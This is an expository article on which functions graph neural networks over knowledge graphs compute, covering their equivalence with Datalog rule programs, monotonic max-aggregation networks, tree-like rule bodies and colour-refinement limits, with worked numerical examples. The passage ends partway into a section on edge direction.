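# What graph neural networks can compute: equivalence with Datalog and its limits

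## What does it mean for a graph neural network to be equivalent to a set of rules?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that takes a graph as input and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each vertex. Each layer of the network updates a vertex's vector using its current value and the vectors of neighbouring vertices. Developers often apply GNNs to knowledge graphs, which store short statements, or facts, about named objects, such as that a certain book is a novel or that a certain person wrote it. The task is usually to produce new facts from the existing ones, such as missing links in the graph or recommendations for a user. A GNN used this way is a function that turns one set of facts into another.

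Datalog, a rule language from database research, defines functions of the same kind. A Datalog program is a finite set of if-then rules that derives new facts from a given set of facts. Each conclusion is justified by the rule that produced it and the facts that matched the rule. A GNN's conclusions come from matrix multiplications, which provide no comparable justification. However, experts need a long time to write and maintain rules, while a GNN learns from examples. For some classes of GNN, researchers have proved that each network computes exactly the same function as some finite set of rules.

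### Datasets and Datalog rules

A dataset, in this setting, is a finite set of facts about named objects, which go by the name of constants. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*, a journal article of April 2026, use a small example about a reader and two books:

- User(bob)
- Novel(crime), Novel(idiot)
- Author(dostoevsky, crime), Author(dostoevsky, idiot)
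- Likes(bob, crime)

The constants are bob, dostoevsky, crime (for *Crime and Punishment*) and idiot (for *The Idiot*). User and Novel are unary predicates, which apply to one constant. Author and Likes are binary predicates, which apply to two constants whose order matters. Distinct constants stand for distinct objects.

A Datalog rule has the form B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → H. Each Bᵢ in the body, and the head H, is an atom, that is, a predicate applied to variables. A rule for recommending books might read:

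Likes(u, y) ∧ Author(x, y) ∧ Author(x, z) → Recommend(u, z)

To apply the rule, we look for ways to replace its variables with constants so that every body atom becomes a fact in the dataset. If we replace u with bob, y with crime, x with dostoevsky and z with idiot, the body atoms become Likes(bob, crime), Author(dostoevsky, crime) and Author(dostoevsky, idiot). All three are in the dataset, so the rule derives Recommend(bob, idiot). We can also replace both y and z with crime, so the rule also derives Recommend(bob, crime), which may be unwanted because Bob already likes that book. Adding the inequality y ≠ z to the body rules out this second match, and the version of Datalog in this literature allows such inequalities.

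For a program P and a dataset D, T_P(D) is the set of all facts we get by applying every rule of P once to the facts of D, which is called one round of application. If P contains only the recommendation rule, without the inequality, T_P(D) contains only the two Recommend facts. Input facts do not carry over automatically, so a program that should keep them needs copying rules such as Novel(x) → Novel(x). These rules look pointless in ordinary Datalog but matter for the comparison with GNNs.

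A rule may also have an empty body, written ⊤. For example, the rule ⊤ → Novel(x) derives Novel for every constant in the dataset, including Bob and Dostoevsky. Database textbooks usually exclude rules whose head contains a variable missing from the body, but they are needed here because a GNN with a large enough constant term in its formula can derive a fact about every vertex, whatever the input.

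### From facts to vectors and back

A GNN operates on vectors, so the dataset must first be converted into a graph with a vector at each vertex. The canonical encoding turns each constant into a vertex and each binary fact into an edge from its first constant to its second, with a different edge colour for each binary predicate. Each unary predicate has a fixed position in the vectors, and a vertex has a 1 in that position if the dataset contains the corresponding fact and a 0 otherwise.

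Suppose the vocabulary has a third unary predicate, Novelist, and the books dataset has no Novelist facts yet. If the vector positions are ordered User, Novel, Novelist, then Bob's vertex starts with (1, 0, 0), each of the two books with (0, 1, 0), and Dostoevsky's vertex with (0, 0, 0). An Author edge leads from dostoevsky to each book, and one Likes edge leads from bob to crime.

Layer ℓ of the network then computes a new vector for each vertex v from the vectors of layer ℓ − 1:

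v_ℓ = σ( A_ℓ v_(ℓ−1) + Σ_c B_ℓ^c agg{ w_(ℓ−1) : an edge of colour c leads from v to w } + b_ℓ )

The matrix A_ℓ holds the weights for the vertex's own previous vector. For each colour c, the aggregation function agg takes the maximum, sum or mean of the c-coloured neighbours' vectors at each position, and the matrix B_ℓ^c holds the weights for the result. If a vertex has no neighbours of some colour, the aggregate for that colour is the zero vector. The bias b_ℓ is a constant vector. The activation function σ acts on each number separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Training sets the entries of A, B and b. After the last layer, every number becomes 1 if it is at least a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

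In this formula, a vertex's neighbours are the vertices its outgoing edges point to. Dostoevsky's vertex therefore receives the vectors of his two novels. The novels have no outgoing edges, so the network computes each novel's new vector from its old one alone.

As an example, a one-layer network with hand-picked weights aggregates by sum, uses ReLU, and has the threshold t = 1. The matrix A has 1, 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix for Author has a single nonzero entry, a 1 that maps the neighbours' Novel position to the vertex's own Novelist position. The matrix for Likes is zero, and the bias is (0, 0, −1). For Dostoevsky's vertex, the sum over the two novels is (0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 2, 0). The Author matrix turns this into (0, 0, 2), and the bias lowers it to (0, 0, 1), so the Novelist entry reaches the threshold.

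| Vertex | Own vector times A | Contribution of neighbours | With bias added | After ReLU and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bob | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| dostoevsky | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| crime | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| idiot | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |

The canonical decoding reverses the encoding by turning each 1 in a vector into a unary fact and each edge into a binary fact. In this example, the output consists of the six original facts and one new fact, Novelist(dostoevsky). We write T_N(D) for the result of encoding D, running the network N and decoding the output. Like T_P, T_N maps datasets to datasets.

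The sizes of the matrices depend on the predicates, not on the number of constants, so the same network runs on any dataset with the same predicates, even if its people and books never occurred in training. The computation doesn't use the names of the constants either, so replacing every occurrence of dostoevsky with tolstoy in the dataset would make the same replacement in the output and change nothing else.

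### Soundness, completeness and equivalence

With both operators in place, the comparison takes three definitions, here in the wording of Tena Cucala and colleagues but for the notation:

- A program P is *sound* for a network N if T_P(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every dataset D. The rules never derive anything that the network does not.
- P is *complete* for N if T_N(D) ⊆ T_P(D) for every dataset D. The rules miss nothing that the network derives.
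- P is *equivalent* to N if it is both, so that T_P(D) = T_N(D) for every D.

Soundness in this sense is a relation between rules and a network, so a sound rule can still be false of the world. If a network learns an incorrect pattern in training, rules that describe that pattern are sound for that network.

The hand-built network above invites an obvious guess about its behaviour: whoever wrote a novel is a novelist.

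Author(x, y) ∧ Novel(y) → Novelist(x)

The rule is unsound, although it agrees with the network on the books dataset, where both derive Novelist(dostoevsky) and no other Novelist facts. On a dataset containing only Author(lee, mockingbird) and Novel(mockingbird), the rule derives Novelist(lee). In the network, Lee's vertex receives 1 from its single neighbour and −1 from the bias, for a total of 0, so the network derives nothing new.

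The formula shows what the right rule is. Let a be 1 if Novelist(x) is already in the input and 0 if not, and let n be the number of novels that x wrote. Before ReLU, the third number at the vertex of x is 2a + n − 1. It reaches the threshold of 1 exactly when a = 1 or n ≥ 2. The network thus requires two novels:

Author(x, y) ∧ Author(x, z) ∧ Novel(y) ∧ Novel(z) ∧ y ≠ z → Novelist(x)

The inequality makes the rule sound. Without it, y and z could both stand for mockingbird, and the rule would be as unsound as the first guess. The rule is not yet complete, because the network also passes on facts from its input. Adding copying rules for User, Novel, Novelist, Author and Likes gives a program of six rules that is equivalent to the network. The equivalence holds on every dataset, because the argument did not depend on a particular one.

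Some networks do not preserve their unary input facts. Tena Cucala and colleagues give an example with two layers, one colour E, and two unary predicates U₁ and U₂. Both layers sum over neighbours, and the threshold is 0.5. The first layer adds 0.1 times a vertex's own U₁ entry to its first position, and adds each neighbour's U₁ entry to both positions. The second layer ignores the neighbours and puts half the sum of the two positions in the second position. The input is U₁(a), U₁(b), E(a, b), E(b, d), E(a, e). After the first layer, the vertex for a has the vector (1.1, 1) and the vertex for b has (0.1, 0). After the second layer, these become (0, 1.05) and (0, 0.05), so the only unary fact in the output is U₂(a). Both U₁ facts are lost because no weight in the second layer leads to the first position.

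The rule U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x) is sound for the network, but the paper offers it only to explain the derivation of U₂(a). It is too narrow to describe the network as a whole. If the input contains only E(a, b) and U₁(b), the rule does not apply because U₁(a) is missing, yet the vertex of a still ends up with 1 in its second position, well above the threshold. After both layers, the number in that position is 0.05 times the vertex's own U₁ entry plus the number of neighbours with U₁, so the vertex's own entry never determines whether the threshold is reached. The shorter rule E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x), together with a copying rule for E, is equivalent to the network. A sound rule can therefore explain a prediction correctly and still contain a condition that the network does not need.

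### All datasets, and one round

The conditions in these definitions must hold for every dataset. There are infinitely many datasets over a given vocabulary, with no maximum size, so no amount of testing can establish equivalence. In the novelist example, a rule and a network agreed on one dataset but gave different results on a smaller one with only two facts. An equivalence theorem guarantees that the rules and the network agree even on inputs that nobody has tried. As long as the encoding and the weights stay fixed, the rules account for every prediction the network will make.

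It is not obvious that such theorems should exist, because adding facts to a dataset can only add to a Datalog program's conclusions, whereas a GNN with a negative weight may lose a conclusion when a new neighbour appears. Summation also seems to be an obstacle, because a GNN sums over all of a vertex's neighbours, however many there are, while a rule has a fixed number of variables and can match only that many constants at a time. Summation was harmless in the novelist network because two novels were enough to reach the threshold and any further novels made no difference.

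The other restriction is that the rules run once. Datalog systems ordinarily feed the conclusions of a program back into it and repeat until nothing new appears, at which point the program has reached its fixpoint. Take a dataset in which carol follows bob, bob follows ann, and ann has heard some piece of news:

Follows(carol, bob), Follows(bob, ann), Informed(ann)

and the rule Follows(x, y) ∧ Informed(y) → Informed(x), with copying rules for both predicates. One round adds Informed(bob). Only a second round adds Informed(carol), and a chain of a thousand followers behind ann would need a thousand rounds to inform the last of them. A GNN layer likewise carries information across one edge, and a network has a fixed number of layers. Three layers can do the work of three such rounds, or of one round with longer rules that follow a chain of up to three edges, but no fixed number of layers suffices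 for chains of every length.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* for the networks they study. The equivalent program may be syntactically recursive, with the same predicate in the body and head of a rule, as Informed is here. But because the rules are applied only once, the network cannot express recursive properties such as reachability, which is whether any path leads from one vertex to another. Running the network again on its own output corresponds to applying the rules a second time, which computes a different function from the one the theorem describes.

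### The main line of work

Most of the theorems come from David Tena Cucala, Bernardo Cuenca Grau, Boris Motik, Egor Kostylev and their co-authors. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues had shown that whenever first-order logic can express what a GNN computes, a much smaller logic can too, but their result leaves open which GNNs first-order logic can express. The Datalog work identifies classes of GNNs in which every network has an equivalent Datalog program. It began with the ICLR 2022 paper *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, in which Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues introduced monotonic GNNs, whose nonnegative weights ensure that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Those networks aggregated only by maximum. The 2023 paper, presented at the KR conference, also allowed sums and proved that unbounded summation gives such networks no power beyond that of a finite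 program. The 2026 journal article extends the 2023 paper with full proofs, algorithms for extracting rules, and experiments on twelve benchmarks for completing knowledge graphs.

### Why the encoding has to be fixed first

The group also changed the encoding between the 2022 and 2023 papers. The 2022 paper gave pairs of constants their own vertices, while the 2023 paper uses the canonical encoding described above. Tena Cucala and colleagues say they made the change because a dataset passes through three steps (encoding, network and decoding), and a theorem about the whole chain does not show which step is responsible for what the chain can compute. In an extreme case, the encoder could find every pair of books by the same author and write the result into the books' vectors. A network with a single layer and trivial weights would then appear to compute which books share an author, when the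 encoder had already computed it.

Real encodings can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In 2019, Christopher Morris and colleagues introduced k-GNNs, which first build a new graph whose vertices represent sets of k vertices from the original. They showed that k-GNNs can distinguish more graphs than standard GNNs can. Tena Cucala and colleagues write a version of this construction, for pairs, as rules in Datalog extended with negation and with terms that name pairs. An ordinary GNN then runs on the new graph, so they conclude that the additional power comes from the encoding.

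More generally, if one program describes the encoder, a second is equivalent to the network under the canonical encoding, and a third describes the decoder, then applying them in that order describes the whole system. The form of each program shows what its step contributes. The canonical encoding serves as the baseline because decoding an encoded dataset returns the original, with nothing added or lost.

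The baseline cannot derive new binary facts. Its layers change only the vectors, so the output graph has the same vertices and edges as the input graph. Since the decoder reads binary facts off the edges, the binary facts of T_N(D) are exactly those of D, whatever the weights, the number of layers or the aggregation function. This is why every equivalent program contains copying rules such as Author(x, y) → Author(x, y), and why the only sound rules with a binary head are tautologies, whose head already appears in their body.

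Under the canonical encoding, a GNN can add only unary facts to a dataset, so no GNN can derive Recommend(bob, idiot) from the books dataset, although a single Datalog rule does so in one round. This limitation matters in practice because the most common task for GNNs on knowledge graphs is link prediction, the search for missing binary facts. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, note that many systems for this task add a separate component after the network. It takes the final vectors of two constants, computes a score for a possible link between them, and predicts the link if the score is high enough. Another solution, used in the 2022 paper, is to give pairs of constants their own vertices.

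## Which rules does a monotonic network with max aggregation compute?

Under the canonical encoding, a GNN's binary output facts are always the same as its binary input facts, so a program that describes the network only has to account for the unary output facts. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every monotonic max GNN is equivalent to a finite program with tree-shaped rule bodies, and that every such program is equivalent to some monotonic max GNN.

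### Conditions on the network

A monotonic max GNN uses the same layer formula as other GNNs, with four restrictions:

- The matrices A_ℓ and B_ℓ^c contain no negative numbers.
- Every layer aggregates by maximum.
- The activation function σ is increasing (a larger input never gives a smaller output), has no negative values, and is unbounded (its values eventually exceed any given number).
- The output function is the step function described earlier, with a threshold t.

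The biases may be negative. ReLU satisfies the conditions on σ. The sigmoid function does not, because its values never exceed 1. ELU, a variant of ReLU, also fails them because it takes negative values.

Because the weights are nonnegative and σ is increasing, raising a number in one layer never lowers a number in the next. The step function preserves this property, so raising a score never changes an output from 1 to 0. Values must also be nonnegative because a vertex without neighbours has an aggregate of 0. If its first neighbour could contribute −3, adding an edge would lower the vertex's score. A negative bias doesn't break monotonicity, since it is the same constant at every vertex and on every dataset, and it lets a network require several conditions at once.

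The arguments below do not use unboundedness. The monotonic networks that Tena Cucala and colleagues introduced in 2022 did not require it. The condition comes from the wider class of networks that also allows sums, where the proofs depend on it.

Monotonic GNNs with max aggregation cannot count a constant's connections. For example, the hand-built novelist network summed over an author's books and needed two novels to reach its threshold. If the same network aggregates by maximum, an author's novels contribute 1 in total, and the bias of −1 cancels it. The network then derives no new novelists, however many novels an author has written.

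### Monotonicity under homomorphisms

Let D and D′ be two datasets, and let h be a function that assigns some constant h(a) to every constant a of D. We call h a homomorphism from D to D′ if replacing each a with h(a) turns every fact of D into a fact of D′. If D′ merely adds facts to D, the mapping that leaves every constant alone is a homomorphism. A homomorphism may also merge constants. Take

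- D: Author(dostoevsky, crime), Author(dostoevsky, idiot), Novel(crime), Novel(idiot)
- D′: Author(dostoevsky, crime), Novel(crime)

The mapping that sends idiot to crime and leaves the other constants alone is a homomorphism from D to D′.

An operator T on datasets is monotonic under homomorphisms if every homomorphism h from a dataset D to a dataset D′ is also a homomorphism from T(D) to T(D′), so that whatever T derives about a on D, it also derives about h(a) on D′. Datalog programs without constants or inequalities have this property. If a rule body matches D, applying h to the matched constants gives a match in D′, so the rule derives the corresponding conclusion there. An inequality can break this property. For example, a rule that calls someone a novelist for writing two different novels derives Novelist(dostoevsky) on D, but not on D′, where h has merged the two novels into one.

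Monotonic max GNNs also have the property. Let h be a homomorphism from D to D′, and run the same network on both datasets. The proof shows, layer by layer, that at every position the number at the vertex of a in D is at most the number at the vertex of h(a) in D′.

At layer 0, every entry is 0 or 1. If the entry for a predicate U is 1 at the vertex of a, then D contains U(a), so D′ contains U(h(a)) and the entry at the vertex of h(a) is also 1.

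For a later layer, we assume that the claim holds one layer earlier and compare the terms of the layer formula:

- *The vertex's own vector.* Its numbers at a are at most those at h(a), and multiplying by nonnegative weights preserves this.
- *The neighbours.* For a colour c and a position j, let b be the neighbour of a with the largest number at position j. The edge from a to b comes from a fact E_c(a, b) in D, so D′ contains E_c(h(a), h(b)), and h(b) is a neighbour of h(a). Its number is at least as large as that of b, so the maximum at h(a) is at least as large as the maximum at a. If a has no neighbours of this colour, its aggregate is 0, and the aggregate at h(a) cannot be lower.
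- *The bias.* It is the same on both sides.

Since σ is increasing, the claim also holds for the new layer. After the last layer, every entry that reaches the threshold at a also reaches it at h(a). Binary facts pass through the network unchanged, so h is a homomorphism between the two outputs.

The neighbour step needs only one counterpart for the single neighbour b. With a sum, each neighbour would need its own counterpart, but merging crime with idiot turns two neighbours into one.

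This property also makes it easy to test whether a rule is sound, even though soundness is defined over infinitely many datasets. We replace each variable with its own constant and run the network once on the facts in the body. For the rule Author(x, y) ∧ Novel(y) → Novelist(x), the test dataset is Author(a, b), Novel(b). If the network doesn't derive Novelist(a), this dataset is a counterexample. If it does, the rule is sound, because any match of the body in another dataset is a homomorphism from the test dataset.

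### Tree-like rules

Datalog rules without inequalities can have bodies of any shape, and most of these shapes are beyond a GNN. A vertex receives vectors from the vertices its edges point to, those vertices receive vectors from the ones their edges point to, and so on for as many steps as there are layers. The rules that match this flow of information have tree-like bodies. Without inequalities, the definition is:

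- The empty body ⊤ is tree-like for x.
- U(x) is tree-like for x, for every unary predicate U.
- If Γ₁ and Γ₂ are tree-like for x and have no variable in common except x, then Γ₁ ∧ Γ₂ is tree-like for x.
- If Γ is tree-like for y and does not contain x, then E(x, y) ∧ Γ is tree-like for x, for every binary predicate E.

A tree-like rule has the form Γ → U(x), where the body Γ is tree-like for x. If we draw an arrow from y to z for each atom E(y, z) in Γ, we get a tree with x at its root. The depth of a variable is the number of arrows from x to it, and its fan-out is the number of its children. The depth of a body is the depth of its deepest variable. A body is (d, f)-tree-like if its depth is at most d and every variable at depth i has fan-out at most f·(d − i).

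Two bodies that qualify:

- Author(x, y) ∧ Novel(y) has depth 1, and x has one child. It is (1, 1)-tree-like.
- Follows(x, y) ∧ Follows(y, z) ∧ Informed(z) ∧ Likes(x, w) ∧ Novel(w) has depth 2. The root x has the children y and w, and y has the child z. It is (2, 1)-tree-like.

Two that do not:

- Author(x, y) ∧ Likes(z, y) describes an author with a book that somebody likes. The arrow between z and y points from the reader to the book, so no path leads from x to z, and nothing about the reader ever reaches the author's vertex.
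- Follows(x, y) ∧ Likes(x, z) ∧ Likes(y, z) describes someone who likes the same thing as a person they follow. Two paths lead from x to z, and these networks cannot check that two paths end at the same constant.

The direction of the arrows is specific to the canonical encoding. The 2022 encoding used undirected edges, and the corresponding definition ignored direction, so the body about authors and readers would have counted as a tree under it.

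### From a network to rules

Let N be a monotonic max GNN with L layers. Let |Col| be the number of edge colours, which is also the number of binary predicates, and let δ_N be the length of the longest vector in any layer. The theorem of Tena Cucala and colleagues states that N is equivalent to the program with the following rules:

- the copying rule E(x, y) → E(x, y) for every binary predicate E
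- every (L, |Col|·δ_N)-tree-like rule without inequalities that is sound for N

Only finitely many rules fit within these limits, up to renaming of variables. The program is sound by construction. For completeness, it must contain a rule that derives each unary fact that N derives on any dataset.

Suppose that N derives U(a) and that a has a thousand neighbours of one colour. A layer uses only the largest number at each position of these neighbours' vectors. Each position's largest number may come from a different neighbour, so a's new vector depends on at most δ_N neighbours of each colour, or |Col|·δ_N altogether. We could delete the edges to all the others without changing that vector.

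We build the rule by tracing these neighbours backwards through the network. We start with the variable x for a and add an atom E_c(x, y), with a fresh variable y, for each neighbour that determines the vector of a in the last layer. We repeat this in each earlier layer, down to the first, for x and every variable added so far. We then add a unary atom for each input fact about the constants these variables stand for. Because every step uses fresh variables, the body is a tree even if the dataset contains cycles or the same constant turns up several times. The root gains children in all L layers, but its children gain their own in at most L − 1, so the permitted fan-out shrinks with depth.

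The body matches the original dataset with a in place of x, so the rule derives U(a). The rule is also sound. Wherever its body matches, the numbers at the matched vertices are at least as large as in the original computation, so the final score again reaches the threshold.

As an example, take a network with one layer, one colour E, ReLU, no bias and threshold 1. It computes only U₃, and the score of x is the sum of

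- 0.8 if U₁(x) is in the input
- 0.7 if some neighbour of x has U₁
- 0.4 if some neighbour of x has U₂

None of these numbers reaches 1 alone, but any two of them do. Together with the copying rule for E, three rules are equivalent to the network:

U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₃(x)

U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₂(y) → U₃(x)

E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ U₂(z) → U₃(x)

The program in the theorem contains many more sound rules for U₃, but these three already derive everything that the others do.

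In the rule with both y and z, the two variables may stand for the same constant. The maximum works on each position separately, so a vertex whose only neighbour has both U₁ and U₂ receives the aggregate (1, 1, 0), and so does a vertex with two neighbours, one with only U₁ and the other with only U₂. A single layer therefore cannot compute the rule E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) ∧ U₂(y) → U₃(x), which requires one neighbour with both predicates. Two layers can compute it, since the first can check both predicates at the vertex for y and the second can pass the result to x.

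### From rules to a network

The 2022 theorem covered only the direction from networks to rules. Tena Cucala and colleagues added the converse in the 2023 paper. They credit this to the canonical encoding, which let them describe the class of rules more precisely.

Let P be a program of (d, f)-tree-like rules without inequalities, plus the copying rules for binary predicates. The equivalent network uses ReLU and has d + 2 layers and threshold 1. To build it, we list all (d, f)-tree-like bodies for x in order of depth. Each position in a hidden vector corresponds to one body, and holds 1 if that body matches the dataset with the vertex's constant in place of x, and 0 otherwise. Layer 1 evaluates the bodies of depth 0, layer 2 adds those of depth 1, and so on until layer d + 1 completes the list.

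Each new position must compute an "and". Suppose a body has k conditions, each represented by a 0 or a 1 in the previous layer. We give each condition the weight 1 and set the bias to 1 − k. If all k conditions hold, the total is k + (1 − k) = 1. If any condition fails, the total is 0 or less, and ReLU turns it into 0.

A body of depth 1 or more requires the unary atoms about x to hold at the vertex itself, and the weight for this condition goes into the matrix A. For each child y of x, it also requires the part of the body below y to hold at some neighbour of the right colour, and the weight for this condition goes into the matrix B for that colour. Because the aggregation takes a maximum, each neighbour condition contributes exactly 1 whether one neighbour meets it or several do. Each layer carries forward the positions from earlier layers with weight 1 and bias 0.

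The last layer computes an "or". If P contains a rule with body τ and head U(x), the position for τ feeds the output for U with weight 1. The layer has no bias. The output for U reaches the threshold when at least one body of a rule with head U(x) matches.

### A worked example

For the rule U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₂(y) → U₃(x), the depth is 1, so the construction gives three layers. The complete list contains 72 bodies, but the rule uses only three of them: U₁(x), U₂(x) and U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₂(y). Without the others, the weights are as follows, with semicolons separating matrix rows.

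| Layer | A | B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 0 0; 0 1 0) | all zeros | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1 0; 0 1; 1 0) | (0 0; 0 0; 0 1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| 3 | (0 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1) | all zeros | (0, 0, 0) |

The third row of layer 2 does the main work. It adds the vertex's own entry for U₁ to the largest entry for U₂ among its neighbours and subtracts 1. We run the network on this dataset:

- U₁(ann), U₁(dan), U₂(bob), U₂(carol)
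- E(ann, bob), E(dan, ann), E(eve, bob), E(eve, carol)

| Vertex | Input | After layer 1 | Third entry of layer 2 before ReLU | After layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| bob | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| carol | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| dan | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
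| eve | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The only unary fact in the output is U₃(ann), which matches the rule. Dan has U₁, but his only neighbour lacks U₂. Eve has two neighbours with U₂ but lacks U₁. If the network summed over neighbours, her total would be 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and the network would wrongly derive U₃(eve), so the construction depends on the maximum. If the program also contained the rule U₂(x) → U₃(x), we would change the middle entry in the last row of A₃ to 1, and the network would derive U₃ for bob and carol too.

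A single layer could compute the original rule by adding the same two entries directly from the input and subtracting 1, so the d + 2 layers that the general method uses are not a minimum. The method needs its first layer for variables with several unary atoms and its last layer for heads with several rules.

### The size of the network

We can use the two theorems to turn a network into a program and the program back into a network. The new network has L + 2 layers, and its matrices and hidden vectors contain only zeros and ones. So real-valued weights and choices of σ other than ReLU don't increase what monotonic max GNNs can express.

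The new network can be enormous, however. Its widest layer has one position for each (d, f)-tree-like body, and Tena Cucala and colleagues give the following upper bound on this width:

(|Col| · 2^δ)^(f^d · (d+1)!)

Here δ is the number of unary predicates. The exponent bounds the number of variables in a body. The base counts the options for each variable, which are 2^δ sets of unary atoms and |Col| colours for the edge from its parent.

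With one colour, three unary predicates, d = 1 and f = 2, the bound is 8⁴ = 4,096, while a direct count gives 360 bodies. If d rises to 2, the bound becomes 8²⁴, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, and the direct count about 5.8 billion. For one colour and d = f = 1, the formula gives 64, slightly below the 72 bodies in the worked example, because its derivation counts only bodies with the maximum number of variables.

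These numbers come from listing every possible rule body, which keeps the proof simple but is rarely necessary. The network for a particular program needs positions only for the parts of that program's rule bodies, at most two for each variable, so a small program always has a small network. In the worked example, three positions replaced 72.

Even a small network may be equivalent only to large programs. Suppose a single layer gives each of twenty unary predicates the weight 0.1 and derives another predicate, Flagged, when the total reaches 1. The network flags every constant that has at least ten of the twenty. If a constant has exactly ten, only a rule that lists those ten can flag it, since a rule with a shorter list would be unsound. Every equivalent program therefore contains at least 184,756 rules, one for each choice of ten predicates out of twenty.

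## Why do some unary facts stay out of reach?

Monotonic max GNNs compute only tree-like rules, and many short rules with a unary head have no equivalent GNN under the canonical encoding. Most of these failures follow from the layer formula, so they affect every GNN of this form, whatever its aggregation function and weights, including negative ones. To prove such a failure, we look for two constants that must get equal vectors from the network, although the rule derives its head for only one of them.

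### Cycles and colour refinement

The following rule picks out the constants that lie on a directed triangle:

E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x) → OnTriangle(x)

We compare two datasets without unary facts:

- a triangle: E(a₁, a₂), E(a₂, a₃), E(a₃, a₁)
- a hexagon: E(b₁, b₂), E(b₂, b₃), E(b₃, b₄), E(b₄, b₅), E(b₅, b₆), E(b₆, b₁)

The rule derives OnTriangle for every constant of the triangle and for no constant of the hexagon. In the network, all nine vertices start with the zero vector. Each has one outgoing edge, and the maximum, sum or mean of a single vector is that vector. If all nine vertices have the vector v after some layer, the next layer therefore gives each the vector σ(Av + Bv + b). The nine vectors stay equal through every layer, so the network derives OnTriangle for all nine constants or for none.

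Unary facts don't help if the labels around the hexagon repeat those around the triangle in the same order. For example, if the triangle's vertices are labelled P, Q and R, and the hexagon's are labelled P, Q, R, P, Q and R, then vertices with the same label still get equal vectors.

An older procedure, colour refinement, describes exactly which vertices a GNN can tell apart. It is also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test. It assigns colours to vertices, which have nothing to do with the edge colours of the encoding:

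- At the start, two vertices have the same colour if they have the same unary facts.
- In each round, two vertices of the same colour keep a common colour only if their neighbours' colours also match, including how often each colour occurs. With several binary predicates, the colours must match for each predicate separately.
- The procedure stops when a round separates no further vertices.

In a chain where dan follows carol, carol follows bob, and bob follows ann, all four start with the same colour. The first round separates ann, who has no outgoing edge. The second separates bob, whose only neighbour now has its own colour, and the third separates carol from dan. On the triangle and the hexagon, the first round separates nothing, so all nine vertices keep the same colour.

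People usually use the test to check whether two graphs have different structures, by comparing how many vertices of each colour they contain. It distinguishes a triangle from a hexagon because one has three vertices and the other has six, but it fails to distinguish two separate triangles from one hexagon.

A layer uses only a vertex's own vector and the collection of its neighbours' vectors, so two vertices with the same colour after ℓ rounds of colour refinement have the same vector after ℓ layers. Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev (2024) prove a converse in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic*. If the layers may use arbitrary functions, an L-layer GNN can compute any yes-or-no property of vertices that has the same answer for any two vertices with the same colour after L rounds. They state this result in terms of graded bisimulation, a notion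 from logic. Two vertices are graded bisimilar exactly when colour refinement never separates them, as Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues (2025) note in *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus*.

Networks that aggregate by maximum distinguish even fewer vertices, since a maximum doesn't depend on how often a vector occurs. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (Bonet, 2026) uses the corresponding version of colour refinement, which compares only which colours occur among the neighbours.

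### What a triangle detector computes instead

Suppose a monotonic GNN with four layers derives OnTriangle(a₁) on the triangle. We can follow the computation backwards from a₁ along four edges, using a fresh variable at each step. This gives the tree-like rule

E(x₀, x₁) ∧ E(x₁, x₂) ∧ E(x₂, x₃) ∧ E(x₃, x₄) → OnTriangle(x₀)

The rule is sound for the network. On a chain of four edges, the vertex for x₀ has the same vector after four layers as a₁ has on the triangle, because the end of the chain is too far away to affect it. Adding edges and facts cannot lower the numbers in a monotonic network, so the network derives OnTriangle for every constant at the start of a path of four edges. This includes every constant on the hexagon and the first constant of a four-edge chain with no cycle.

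The triangle rule is sound for this network too. Replacing x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ with x, y, z, x and y turns the body of the chain rule into the body of the triangle rule. In Tena Cucala and colleagues' terms, the chain rule subsumes the triangle rule, meaning that it derives everything the triangle rule derives. So a sound rule with a cycle in its body is no evidence that the network detects cycles. Adding layers only lengthens the chain, and a network with L layers still derives OnTriangle at the start of every path of L edges.

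A similar comparison works for bodies in which two paths meet, such as that of the rule

Follows(x, y) ∧ Likes(x, z) ∧ Likes(y, z) → SharesTaste(x)

Suppose that in one dataset Ann follows Bob and both like jazz. In a second dataset, Ann still follows Bob and likes jazz, but Bob likes chess. The vertices for jazz and chess have no unary facts and no outgoing edges, so their vectors are equal in every layer. Bob's vertex therefore has the same vector in both datasets, and so does Ann's. However, the rule derives SharesTaste(ann) only in the first dataset.

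### Edges that point the wrong way

In the 2026 article, Tena Cucala and colleagues motivate their work with a rule for recommending books to a single user. Since there is only one user, Likes and Recommend are unary:

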